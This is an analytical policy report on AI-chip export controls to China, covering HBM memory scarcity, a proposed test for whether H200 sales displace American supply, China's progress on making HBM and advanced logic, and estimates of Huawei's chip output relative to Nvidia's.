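The longest forecasts of scarcity come from companies that sell memory, or from people with an interest in their shares. Sellers benefit from these forecasts because a customer who expects years of shortage is more likely to sign a five-year contract at today's prices. The Korean broker KB Securities warned that available memory could "effectively run out" in 2027, and argued in the same analysis that Samsung's and SK Hynix's shares were far too cheap (Kim, in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*). It also reported that the two companies had less than ten days of inventory, which is a more concrete sign of scarcity.

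The shortage is also partly deliberate, according to the market research firm IDC (2026), which says the big memory makers are limiting supply and putting profit ahead of volume. They have reason to be careful, because for 60 years memory companies have expanded together when prices were high, and prices have crashed when the new factories opened. An expert interviewed by Fortune expects the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude".

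In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, written for CSIS, Howell (2026) also warns of the risk of overcapacity. In *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, Wang (2026) reports that investors have similar doubts. Even after its record results in October, SK Hynix's share price was about half its mid-year peak, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The company's finance chief acknowledged that customers were looking more closely at whether their projects would be profitable.

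These sources disagree mostly about what happens from 2028. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, expects that year to be the turning point, as new factories increase production. Scarcity is a reasonable assumption for chips made in 2026 and most of 2027, but much less so for a policy meant to last until 2030.

### IFP's test for displacement

The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not reduce American supply, but gives no method for checking. IFP proposed one. It treats newly made chips as displacing American supply if three conditions hold:

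- The chips for China use at least one of the same manufacturing inputs as comparable or better chips for American users.
- At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
- The scarce input would otherwise have gone into chips for American users.

Memory meets the first condition most clearly. The H200 and Nvidia's newer B200 both use eight-layer stacks of HBM3E, so Nvidia can use the same stack in either chip without the supplier changing anything. Other chips compete with the H200 less directly. Rubin, for example, uses HBM4, but SK Hynix and Micron make the dies for HBM3E and HBM4 on the same production process, so H200 orders can take factory time from HBM4 if they continue for long enough.

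Continued H200 production could also delay TSMC's conversion of 5 nm logic lines to 3 nm. TSMC makes the H200 on a version of its 5 nm technology, which shares 85 to 90% of its tools with 3 nm. The overlap in packaging is smaller because the H200 uses CoWoS-S while Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, although Google's TPU v7 also uses CoWoS-S. Amkor, an American packaging company, reportedly handles most of the H200s for China, which reduces demand for TSMC's packaging capacity.

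All three HBM makers have sold out their 2026 production, which IFP could cite as evidence of scarcity. Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand for memory.

The third condition is harder to prove because it depends on what suppliers would have done without the Chinese orders. IFP notes that about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so freed parts would probably go mostly to American users. Nvidia's decisions offer more direct evidence. In early March 2026, while Beijing was still withholding import approvals, the company reportedly stopped making H200s and switched the capacity to Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. Later that month, Jensen Huang said H200 production would resume.

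In November, Washington restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Nvidia's Colette Kress replied that demand for Vera Rubin and other advanced chips was high enough to prevent any loss, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress had an incentive to reassure investors, but if she is right, other customers are waiting to buy the chips that would have served Chinese companies.

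### Old stock and new production

The test is different for chips that already exist. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Their memory and packaging were already used up, so blocking their export would not free any parts for newer chips. Selling them to China reduces American supply only if an American customer would have bought them at the price offered to Chinese buyers.

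Public evidence that sales to China reduce American supply is weak. Nvidia's worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. But cloud companies were still renting out all their older chips, and the typical rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. American companies still wanted to use H200s, even if few were buying new ones.

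A lower price might change that. Chinese customers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000 each, compared with $30,000–34,000 from online sellers in the United States. But some large American buyers seem to have paid $17,000–19,000. Under IFP's test, a sale to China counts as displacement if even one American customer is willing to pay the Chinese price. Only Nvidia and its customers know whether such a customer exists, so BIS would have to ask them.

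Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s for China in early 2026, when all the main inputs were scarce, and IFP concludes that these new chips probably did reduce American supply. Permission to export old stock can also encourage a company to make more of the same chips, so BIS can separate old stock from new production only if it asks when each chip was made.

Whether chips came from old stock or new production also matters for the about 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. All of them could have come from old stock. Any that Nvidia made in 2026 used memory that American companies wanted, but had not yet added to computing power in the United States or China.

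### What each new H200 costs

IFP calculates the loss from the number of HBM stacks in each chip. An H200 has six and a B200 has eight:

6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 B200s for each H200

On this basis, making 100,000 H200s for China means making 75,000 fewer B200s. The B200 is also much faster, at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H200. For each H200, the United States therefore loses:

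0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations per second

3,375 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

America loses 1.7 times as much processing power as China gains. The ratio is nearly 2 if the memory would otherwise have gone into AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and about 2.6 if it would have gone into Microsoft's Maia 200.

These ratios compare arithmetic speed, but decoding depends more on memory, so the loss there is smaller. Three-quarters of a B200's memory is 144 GB, and an H200 has 141 GB. The United States would therefore give up about as much memory as China received, although the B200 reads its memory faster.

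Exporting a million H200s to China, the number IFP thought the January rule might allow, would delay some American orders but would not affect most of the supply. Epoch estimates that the parts in an H200 cost $3,480, so the parts for a million would cost about $3.5 billion. Even if all of that were spent on memory, it would equal only a tenth of the $35 billion HBM market of 2025.

### The assumption that matters most

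The calculation assumes that the supply of HBM is completely fixed, so that every stack in an H200 is one fewer for an American chip. IFP presents its figures as the maximum possible loss for this reason. If a Chinese order leads memory companies to make some additional stacks, or if some of the stacks would have gone to buyers in other countries, the American loss shrinks in proportion. The break-even point is:

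1,979 ÷ 3,375 ≈ 0.59

The United States loses more processing power than China gains only if at least 59% of the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s for American users. If the figure were 75%, in line with America's share of the world's AI computing power, the United States would lose about 1.3 times as much processing power as China gains, rather than 1.7 times.

The ratio also depends on the fact that memory, rather than logic, is the limiting part. A B200 contains two logic dies, each about as large as the single die in an H200. If logic wafers were the limit, each H200 would displace half a B200, and the ratio would be only about 1.1. Growing pressure on TSMC's advanced factories could therefore mean that each H200 reduces American supply by less than IFP calculated, even as chips in general became harder to get.

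Treating HBM supply as fixed is realistic in the short run, because memory companies cannot build a factory in time to fill next year's orders. They could still raise output somewhat if they are holding back production, as IDC describes. The assumption is much weaker over several years, because large orders give these companies the money and confidence to expand.

The direct trade-off between the H200 and the B200 is also becoming less relevant. The B300, which needs taller memory stacks than the H200, already made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales at the end of 2025, and SK Hynix expected its HBM4 sales to overtake its HBM3E sales in the last quarter of 2026. Nvidia cannot use an H200's memory in these newer chips, so cancelling an H200 order would help American customers only after memory companies had changed what they produce.

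Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026, so the test matters mainly for future sales. If Nvidia resumed production for China in 2027, there would still be a strong case that those sales reduced American supply. If memory makers have spare capacity by 2028, Chinese orders would take little or nothing from American buyers, and the remaining argument against selling would be that the chips add to China's computing power.

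## Whether China can make its own high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the tightest limit on how many AI chips China can make, and how much an imported chip adds to China's computing power depends on that number. Chinese factories can make more logic dies than Chinese designers can pair with the HBM they have. Most of the HBM in Huawei's chips has come from South Korea. In 2026, CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, began producing HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use, but only in small quantities.

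### How long the stockpile lasts

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took full effect. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) traces 11.4 million of them directly to Samsung, which had failed to win much business from Western chip designers. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million would in theory be enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's leading chip of 2025.

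The real number is lower, because Huawei did not get every stack and some chips fail in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 80% of its packaged chips work. On those assumptions, about 300,000 of the older 910B chips, with four stacks each, used up 1.5 million stacks, and 610,000 910Cs used 6.1 million. About 2.8 million stacks were left at the start of 2026:

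2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 more 910Cs

Epoch expects Huawei to use up this remainder during 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. TrendForce reports that sources told CSIS Huawei thought it had enough for a full year of production. All three estimates have the stockpile running out in 2025 or 2026, and they differ partly because nobody outside Huawei knows how much smuggled memory it has added.

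The stockpile helps explain why Huawei's output held up in 2025. McGuire cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that a lack of memory would limit Huawei to 200,000–300,000 chips that year. But in September 2025 Patel and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, put the year's output at 805,000 chips and expected it to fall to about 300,000 in 2026.

The remaining stockpile is also of limited use. Most of it is HBM2E, an older generation with 16 GB per stack. Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT holds four stacks and needs at least 24 GB in each, at HBM3 speed or better, so the HBM2E can only go into older chips.

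### Memory removed from exported chips

Some companies have exported HBM to China attached to very simple processors, because the December 2024 rule covers only HBM sold separately. SemiAnalysis exposed one such operation in 2025 and thought it had stopped, because the revenue of the companies involved had returned to normal.

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported in November 2026 that the technique was catching on. Its sources were unnamed smugglers, Huawei customers and people familiar with Huawei's supply chain. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out that the report gave no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix say they follow the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

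The prices in the report suggest that this trade is not meeting demand. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). An AI chip needs six to eight units, so at that price its memory alone would cost $24,000–32,000. Chinese companies had been offered complete H200s, each with six stacks of HBM3E, for about $27,000 apiece.

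Brokers also sell surplus stock from cancelled projects and memory taken from old Nvidia chips, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). By May 2026 South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations, more than in all of 2025. Roughly a third involved strategic goods, a category that includes chips but is much broader than HBM.

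Epoch AI estimates the quantity from the unusual revenue of two companies that analysts suspect of this trade, assuming a price of $15 per GB and that 80% of the memory goes to Huawei. That would be enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative, and the assumed price is a particular weakness. At $4,000, a 24 GB stack costs about $167 per GB. The suspected companies presumably charge less than a broker at the end of the chain, but even at $50 per GB, the same revenue would represent less than a third as much memory.

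### CXMT's first HBM3E

Nearly everything public about CXMT's HBM comes from unnamed sources. The Information first reported on 31 August 2026 that CXMT had begun making HBM3E and planned to expand production in 2027, according to The Standard's *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports*. This was reportedly "risk production", an early run before the manufacturer has fully qualified the process. Alibaba's chip division T-Head and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon were reportedly testing the memory with their processors. CXMT has not confirmed the reports, and its share prospectus lists no HBM project.

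In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the plans as saying that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, The Standard). One of them said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in tests. CXMT had sent customers a standard version and another with changes meant to raise the yield, and it expected to begin limited production by the end of the year.

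At those yields, CXMT has to start between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many units as SK Hynix for each one it can sell. It can afford to, because it made a profit of ¥132 billion ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. But the profit came from ordinary DRAM, on which CXMT's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of the year. Every wafer it moves to HBM means giving up some of those sales, which makes HBM expensive for CXMT to produce during the memory boom.

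CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least ¥17.1 billion ($2.5 billion), due by the end of 2026, with capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is one stack, the plant could supply HBM for only 45,000 eight-stack chips a year, which would be very little for the money. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all the HBM that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to make by then. SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI put CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafers a month in late 2025. They show it growing sixfold in 2026, to 30,000 a month, then reaching 55,000 the following year and 100,000 in 2028. Wccftech cites a Korean newspaper report that CXMT plans to devote about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, or 20% of its capacity.

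XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since early 2024. The line is designed for 3,000 wafers a month, and XMC has not confirmed any production.

### Huawei's own memory

Huawei designs its own memory but does not say who makes it. It announced two types for the Ascend 950 series. HiBL 1.0 gives the 950PR 1.6 TB per second of bandwidth, and HiZQ 2.0 gives the 950DT 4 TB per second. Huawei calls both HBM, but Epoch AI thinks HiBL is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, and in a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies for HBM. If Epoch is right, large shipments of the 950PR are weak evidence of whether China can make HBM.

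In November 2026 a more ambitious Huawei design appeared on the draft programme of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, which takes place in February 2027. The paper's title, which Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, gives in full, describes memory with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, and five layers joined by hybrid bonding. The extra connections could make up for slower DRAM. HBM4 reaches about 2 TB per second with 2,048 connections at 8 gigabits per second each. With 4,096 connections, 4 gigabits per second would be enough:

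4,096 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB per second

That is only slightly faster than HBM2E, which runs at about 3.6 gigabits per second. Huawei has not published the actual rate.

Huawei's design bonds whole wafers together before cutting them up, so the manufacturer cannot remove bad dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked and none could be repaired, only 59% of five-layer stacks (0.9⁵) would have five good layers, even with perfect bonding. The manufacturer, the yield and the prospects for mass production are unknown, according to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026).

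Huawei's plans for its next flagship chip suggest that it does not expect to have enough Chinese-made HBM soon. The Information's unnamed sources said Huawei had told some customers that the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

### Which steps depend on restricted tools

The ban on selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China matters most for the DRAM dies. Zakaria examined each production step in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* and found that in late 2025 CXMT was three generations of DRAM behind the leaders, with a process good enough for HBM3. Micron had made the next two generations with older deep ultraviolet machines by printing the finest layers in several passes, and it used EUV for only one layer in the generation after that. Zakaria concludes that CXMT can probably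 follow Micron as far as the DRAM for HBM4, but will struggle with HBM4E and later versions.

CXMT seems to be on that path. It says its newest process prints features of 11.95 nanometres using multiple passes. The research firm TechInsights measured 14.8 nanometres on the previous process but has not yet examined the new one. By some estimates, even where advanced DRAM can be made without EUV, using it cuts the number of process steps by 20 to 30% and raises yield by 3 to 5%.

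The vertical connections through each die seem less of an obstacle. They are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep, and the United States restricts the machines that etch them. But the Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises a machine that can etch holes as narrow as 1 micrometre, although toolmakers may exaggerate and the width is not a measure of speed or reliability. According to Epoch, Tokyo Electron can also still sell CXMT etching machines that the American company Lam Research cannot. The machines that fill the holes with copper are also restricted.

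Stacking depends more on experience than on restricted tools. Patel and colleagues say that some newer bonding machines are restricted but older ones can do the work more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT has reportedly adopted SK Hynix's bonding method, which uses a liquid compound that SK Hynix developed over several years with the Japanese company Namics. Namics supplies the compound only to SK Hynix, so CXMT needs another supplier. It must also learn to keep very thin dies from warping, as SK Hynix had to.

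One bad die can ruin a whole stack, so manufacturers try to find faulty dies before stacking them and afterwards look for misaligned layers and gaps in the bonds. China can still buy the inspection instruments from KLA, Onto Innovation and Camtek, according to Epoch's list of stacking tools.

Small improvements at each layer would greatly increase the final yield. If all of CXMT's losses came from adding layers to an eight-layer stack, a final yield of 20 to 30% would mean that each layer succeeded 82 to 86% of the time. On the same assumption, SK Hynix's 70% yield would mean about 96% per layer. Reuters's sources did not say where CXMT's losses occur. If most come from stacking, practice could raise the yield quickly, but if they come from making fine DRAM, the lack of EUV will be harder to overcome.

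HBM4's base die is a further difficulty, because the leading memory makers increasingly have foundries make it on a logic process. CXMT could make the die on a DRAM process, as Micron does for HBM4, but would lose about 10% of the bandwidth. HBM4E will probably need finer logic than China's foundries can produce with a good yield. TSMC could in theory supply CXMT, but experts told Zakaria that it might refuse because of political tensions.

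### The forecast of 600,000 chips

In February 2026 AI Frontiers published one of the higher estimates of China's output. It expected Chinese companies to make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. It assumed eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70%. The result is right only if the 7 million are finished stacks:

7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 612,000 chips

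If they were single dies, with eight in each stack, they would make 875,000 stacks and only about 77,000 chips.

The 70% is the share of packaged AI chips that work. At 50%, the same stacks would make about 440,000 chips, and at 90% about 790,000. The yield of the memory itself comes earlier and could matter more. AI Frontiers did not give the memory yield behind its 7 million stacks. If it assumed 70%, as at SK Hynix, China would have to start 10 million stacks. With the same 10 million starts, lower memory yields give much lower totals:

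| Memory yield | Usable stacks | AI chips, at a packaging yield of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 million | 612,000 |
| 50% | 5 million | 437,000 |
| 30% | 3 million | 262,000 |
| 20% | 2 million | 175,000 |

The yields of 20 to 30% that Reuters reported are for HBM3E, which is harder to make than the HBM3 in the forecast. But CXMT delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In late November, Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

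Epoch AI later estimated that CXMT and XMC will supply Huawei with enough memory for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Each 950DT has four stacks, half as many as the chips in AI Frontiers' earlier forecast, so this comes to 960,000 stacks. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. Including the rest of CXMT's output raises the total to about 1.2 million stacks, enough for 155,000 eight-stack chips, or about a quarter of the number AI Frontiers expected. Even this may be too high, because Epoch modeled wafer capacity rather than counting finished memory, and CXMT's HBM3E was only approaching limited production when the year was nearly over.

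### Forecasts of a short and a long delay

In December 2024, Wang estimated in *Export Controls and HBM* that CXMT would need six to eight years to match the best HBM of the time, or longer if the restrictions on tools slowed it. Wang expected the Chinese chip industry to feel the effects in late 2025 or 2026, once it had used up what it had bought in advance. Zakaria's article reports a forecast that CXMT's HBM3 yield would stay below 40% until the second half of 2026.

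Others expected a much shorter delay. CXMT had started mass production of HBM2 well before its 2026 target, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. Fudzilla's *China ships HBM3 as local chipmakers catch up* (2025) reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and that the trade publication DigiTimes expected full production before the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware had little doubt that China could make HBM3 in volume in 2026 or 2027, but warned that stacking and packaging might limit supply.

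The optimists were closer on the technology. CXMT made its first HBM3E about two years after SK Hynix and Samsung began selling theirs, and less than two years after Wang's forecast. But its yield is unusually low, and people familiar with the company still put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to Asianet Newsable. Patel and colleagues had also thought CXMT would probably make HBM3E in 2026, but expected it to make only about 2 million stacks of HBM that year. That was a much better forecast than AI Frontiers' 7 million.

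Those who expected a long delay were right about volume and about when the shortage would begin. DigiTimes was wrong about full production in 2025. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the cost of HBM was raising the prices of Chinese AI chips. Two people said Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Cambricon and two smaller designers had also raised prices, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The worldwide memory shortage accounts for part of these increases, but the sources also said that Chinese companies pay several times what foreign buyers do, which suggests that the export controls also contribute.

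The gap could narrow considerably over the next two years. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and expects this to fall to 11 times by 2028. The forecast depends on CXMT improving its yields and more than tripling the wafers it devotes to HBM. An analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. To expand after that, CXMT would need more foreign machines or Chinese replacements, and the MATCH Act would restrict some of the lithography and etching tools it can still buy.

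## Whether Chinese processors can replace imported ones

More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will help China only as far as its processors can use it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, and expects that ratio to reach 9 by 2028. Chinese processors already run a major AI service for many users, and several companies have trained sizeable models on them. But China makes too few to meet its own demand, and the fastest American chips are several times faster than Chinese ones.

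### What SMIC can make with older machines

US rules bar TSMC from making Huawei's AI chips, so Huawei relies on SMIC, the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class chips. SMIC's most advanced process in production is N+3, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open the same chip and found that its circuits are about as dense as those of TSMC's N6, a process several generations old. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

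SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and its deep ultraviolet machines cannot print such fine patterns directly. Ahmad and Wagner infer that it makes the fins of its transistors, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current, by quadruple patterning:

1. The factory prints parallel lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, so the spacing is now 64 nanometres.
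3. It repeats the process with the walls in place of the lines, which halves the spacing to 32 nanometres.
4. Further exposures cut the pattern into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

The extra steps reduce the number of wafers a factory can process, and a film of the wrong thickness or a misplaced cut can ruin the circuit. The finished chips also use more power. The Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster on 1 watt. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's designs.

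Defects do the most damage to large chips. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. If defects are equally common everywhere on the wafer, the yield of a larger die is 0.7 raised to the ratio of the two areas:

- 400 mm²: 0.7^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35%
- 665 mm²: 0.7^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 18%
- 800 mm²: 0.7^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

This probably explains why Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has smaller logic dies than the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of only about 400, which makes it about a third slower.

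Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend AI chip to use LogicFolding before 2030.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) reports under 20,000 wafers a month in February and a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Patel and colleagues had forecast 45,000 for SMIC alone by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. An estimate from the investment bank UBS, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, supports the lower end. UBS puts all Chinese production at 28 nanometres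 and below at 30,000–50,000 wafers a month, and 7-nanometre chips are only part of that.

Equipment is a bigger obstacle to expansion than money. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in early 2026 that some key machines would stand idle that year because the company could not buy the equipment that goes with them. Huawei is also building up its own supply. In August 2025 TrendForce relayed a Financial Times report that three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

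Whether logic capacity limits Chinese AI chip production depends mostly on yield. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35%, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s at two dies each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take fewer than 4,000 wafers a month at that yield. At a yield of 10%, they would take about 12,500 a month, which is most of Nikkei's figure. Huawei's phones also need wafers from the same lines.

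*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). HBM is still probably the tighter limit for chips that need it, but about half of Huawei's 2026 chips use other memory, and a shortage of logic dies would matter more for those.

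### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Until recently, counts of Huawei's chips were a poor guide to what SMIC could make, because Huawei also had dies made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues found that it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, which it describes as a shell company. The January 2025 rule on foundries is meant to stop companies from ordering chips in another company's name.

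These dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the total is:

507,000 + 152,000 + (2 × 653,000) ≈ 1.97 million dies

Huawei would have needed only about 2.5 million chips, even if a fifth of them had failed in packaging. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies inside. McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was making large numbers by 2025, but that Huawei lacked the memory to use them all.

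The Ascend 950 is better evidence of Chinese manufacturing ability, because it is a new design that SMIC makes on N+3. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026.

### Huawei's chips and their rivals

The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic dies. Huawei intends the 950PR, with its slower memory, for prefill, while the 950DT is better at decoding. This table compares them with Nvidia's chips, using total processing performance (TPP) for arithmetic speed:

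| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,700 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,300 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,300 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 | 22 |

The 950DT has about half the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 has more than six times the 950DT's arithmetic speed when the B300's 4-bit arithmetic is counted. Nvidia's slightly older B200 is only about four times as fast as the 950DT on 8-bit numbers.

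Huawei's chips also perform somewhat worse than expected from their specifications. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to perform 60% as well as an H100, although it has 80% of the H100's TPP. The likely reason is that CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is much less mature.

Price is another weakness. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, half as much as a B300, which would give the two chips the same bandwidth per dollar. But the quoted price had passed 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, by September 2026. At that price, the 950DT provides little more than half the B300's bandwidth per dollar.

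Huawei's Chinese rivals are much smaller. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. Its Siyuan 590 has about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, so it is roughly a quarter as fast as an H100. According to CSIS, Alibaba's T-Head has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 Zhenwu 810E chips. The chip is said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20, so 100,000 would match only about 15,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. At least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each, and they compete for the same wafers and memory.

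### Joining weak chips into large systems

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 GPUs in one. Multiplying the table's per-chip figures by the number of chips gives the Huawei system about 1.25 times the TPP of 72 B300s and more than twice the memory and bandwidth, but with more than five times as many chips. Huawei has deployed over 1,000 of these systems, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*.

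The larger system also needs optical links between racks, and more switches and cables. These use power and floor space, and they fail more often than the short copper connections inside a single rack. The extra electricity matters less in China, which has plenty of generating capacity.

Communication between chips is harder to fix. Each 910C can send 0.4 TB per second to the others, compared with 0.9 TB for each Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's rack. In both systems, all the chips can send at full speed at once. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, too many for all of them to do this. It has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in total. Data for a distant chip must pass through shared links that may be congested, so programmers have to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

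Mixture-of-experts models suit systems built from many chips, because operators can spread the experts across them. Each chip then holds fewer weights, and the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI thinks good software could narrow Huawei's disadvantage in this way, but notes that Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge how well its largest systems work.

### McGuire's forecast and Huawei's 2026 output

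In December 2025 McGuire tested whether Huawei could make enough chips to compensate for their lower speed. He multiplied the number of chips each company would make by their total processing performance (TPP), using a middle and a high estimate for Huawei. For Nvidia, he assumed that output would grow by half each year and that each new chip would account for 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second.

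| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, middle estimate | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high estimate | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high estimate | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve quickly. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and seventeen times by the second half of 2027.

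Huawei has made more chips than his middle estimate. Epoch AI puts its output at 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 total consists of 430,000 910Cs, each worth about 0.8 of an H100, and 1.07 million 950s, each worth about half:

(430,000 × 0.8) + (1,070,000 × 0.5) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share is just under 4%, which matches McGuire's high estimate. Epoch AI's uncertainty range goes no higher than 6%.

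Huawei does slightly better on memory bandwidth. If Epoch AI's figures apply to the whole range, its 2026 chips have as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or 5 to 6% of Nvidia's total. The comparison also leaves out other designers, but including them would probably widen the American lead. McGuire calculated that Google's chips added 34% to Nvidia's computing power in 2025, while the 300,000 chips Cambricon plans would add 12% to Huawei's.

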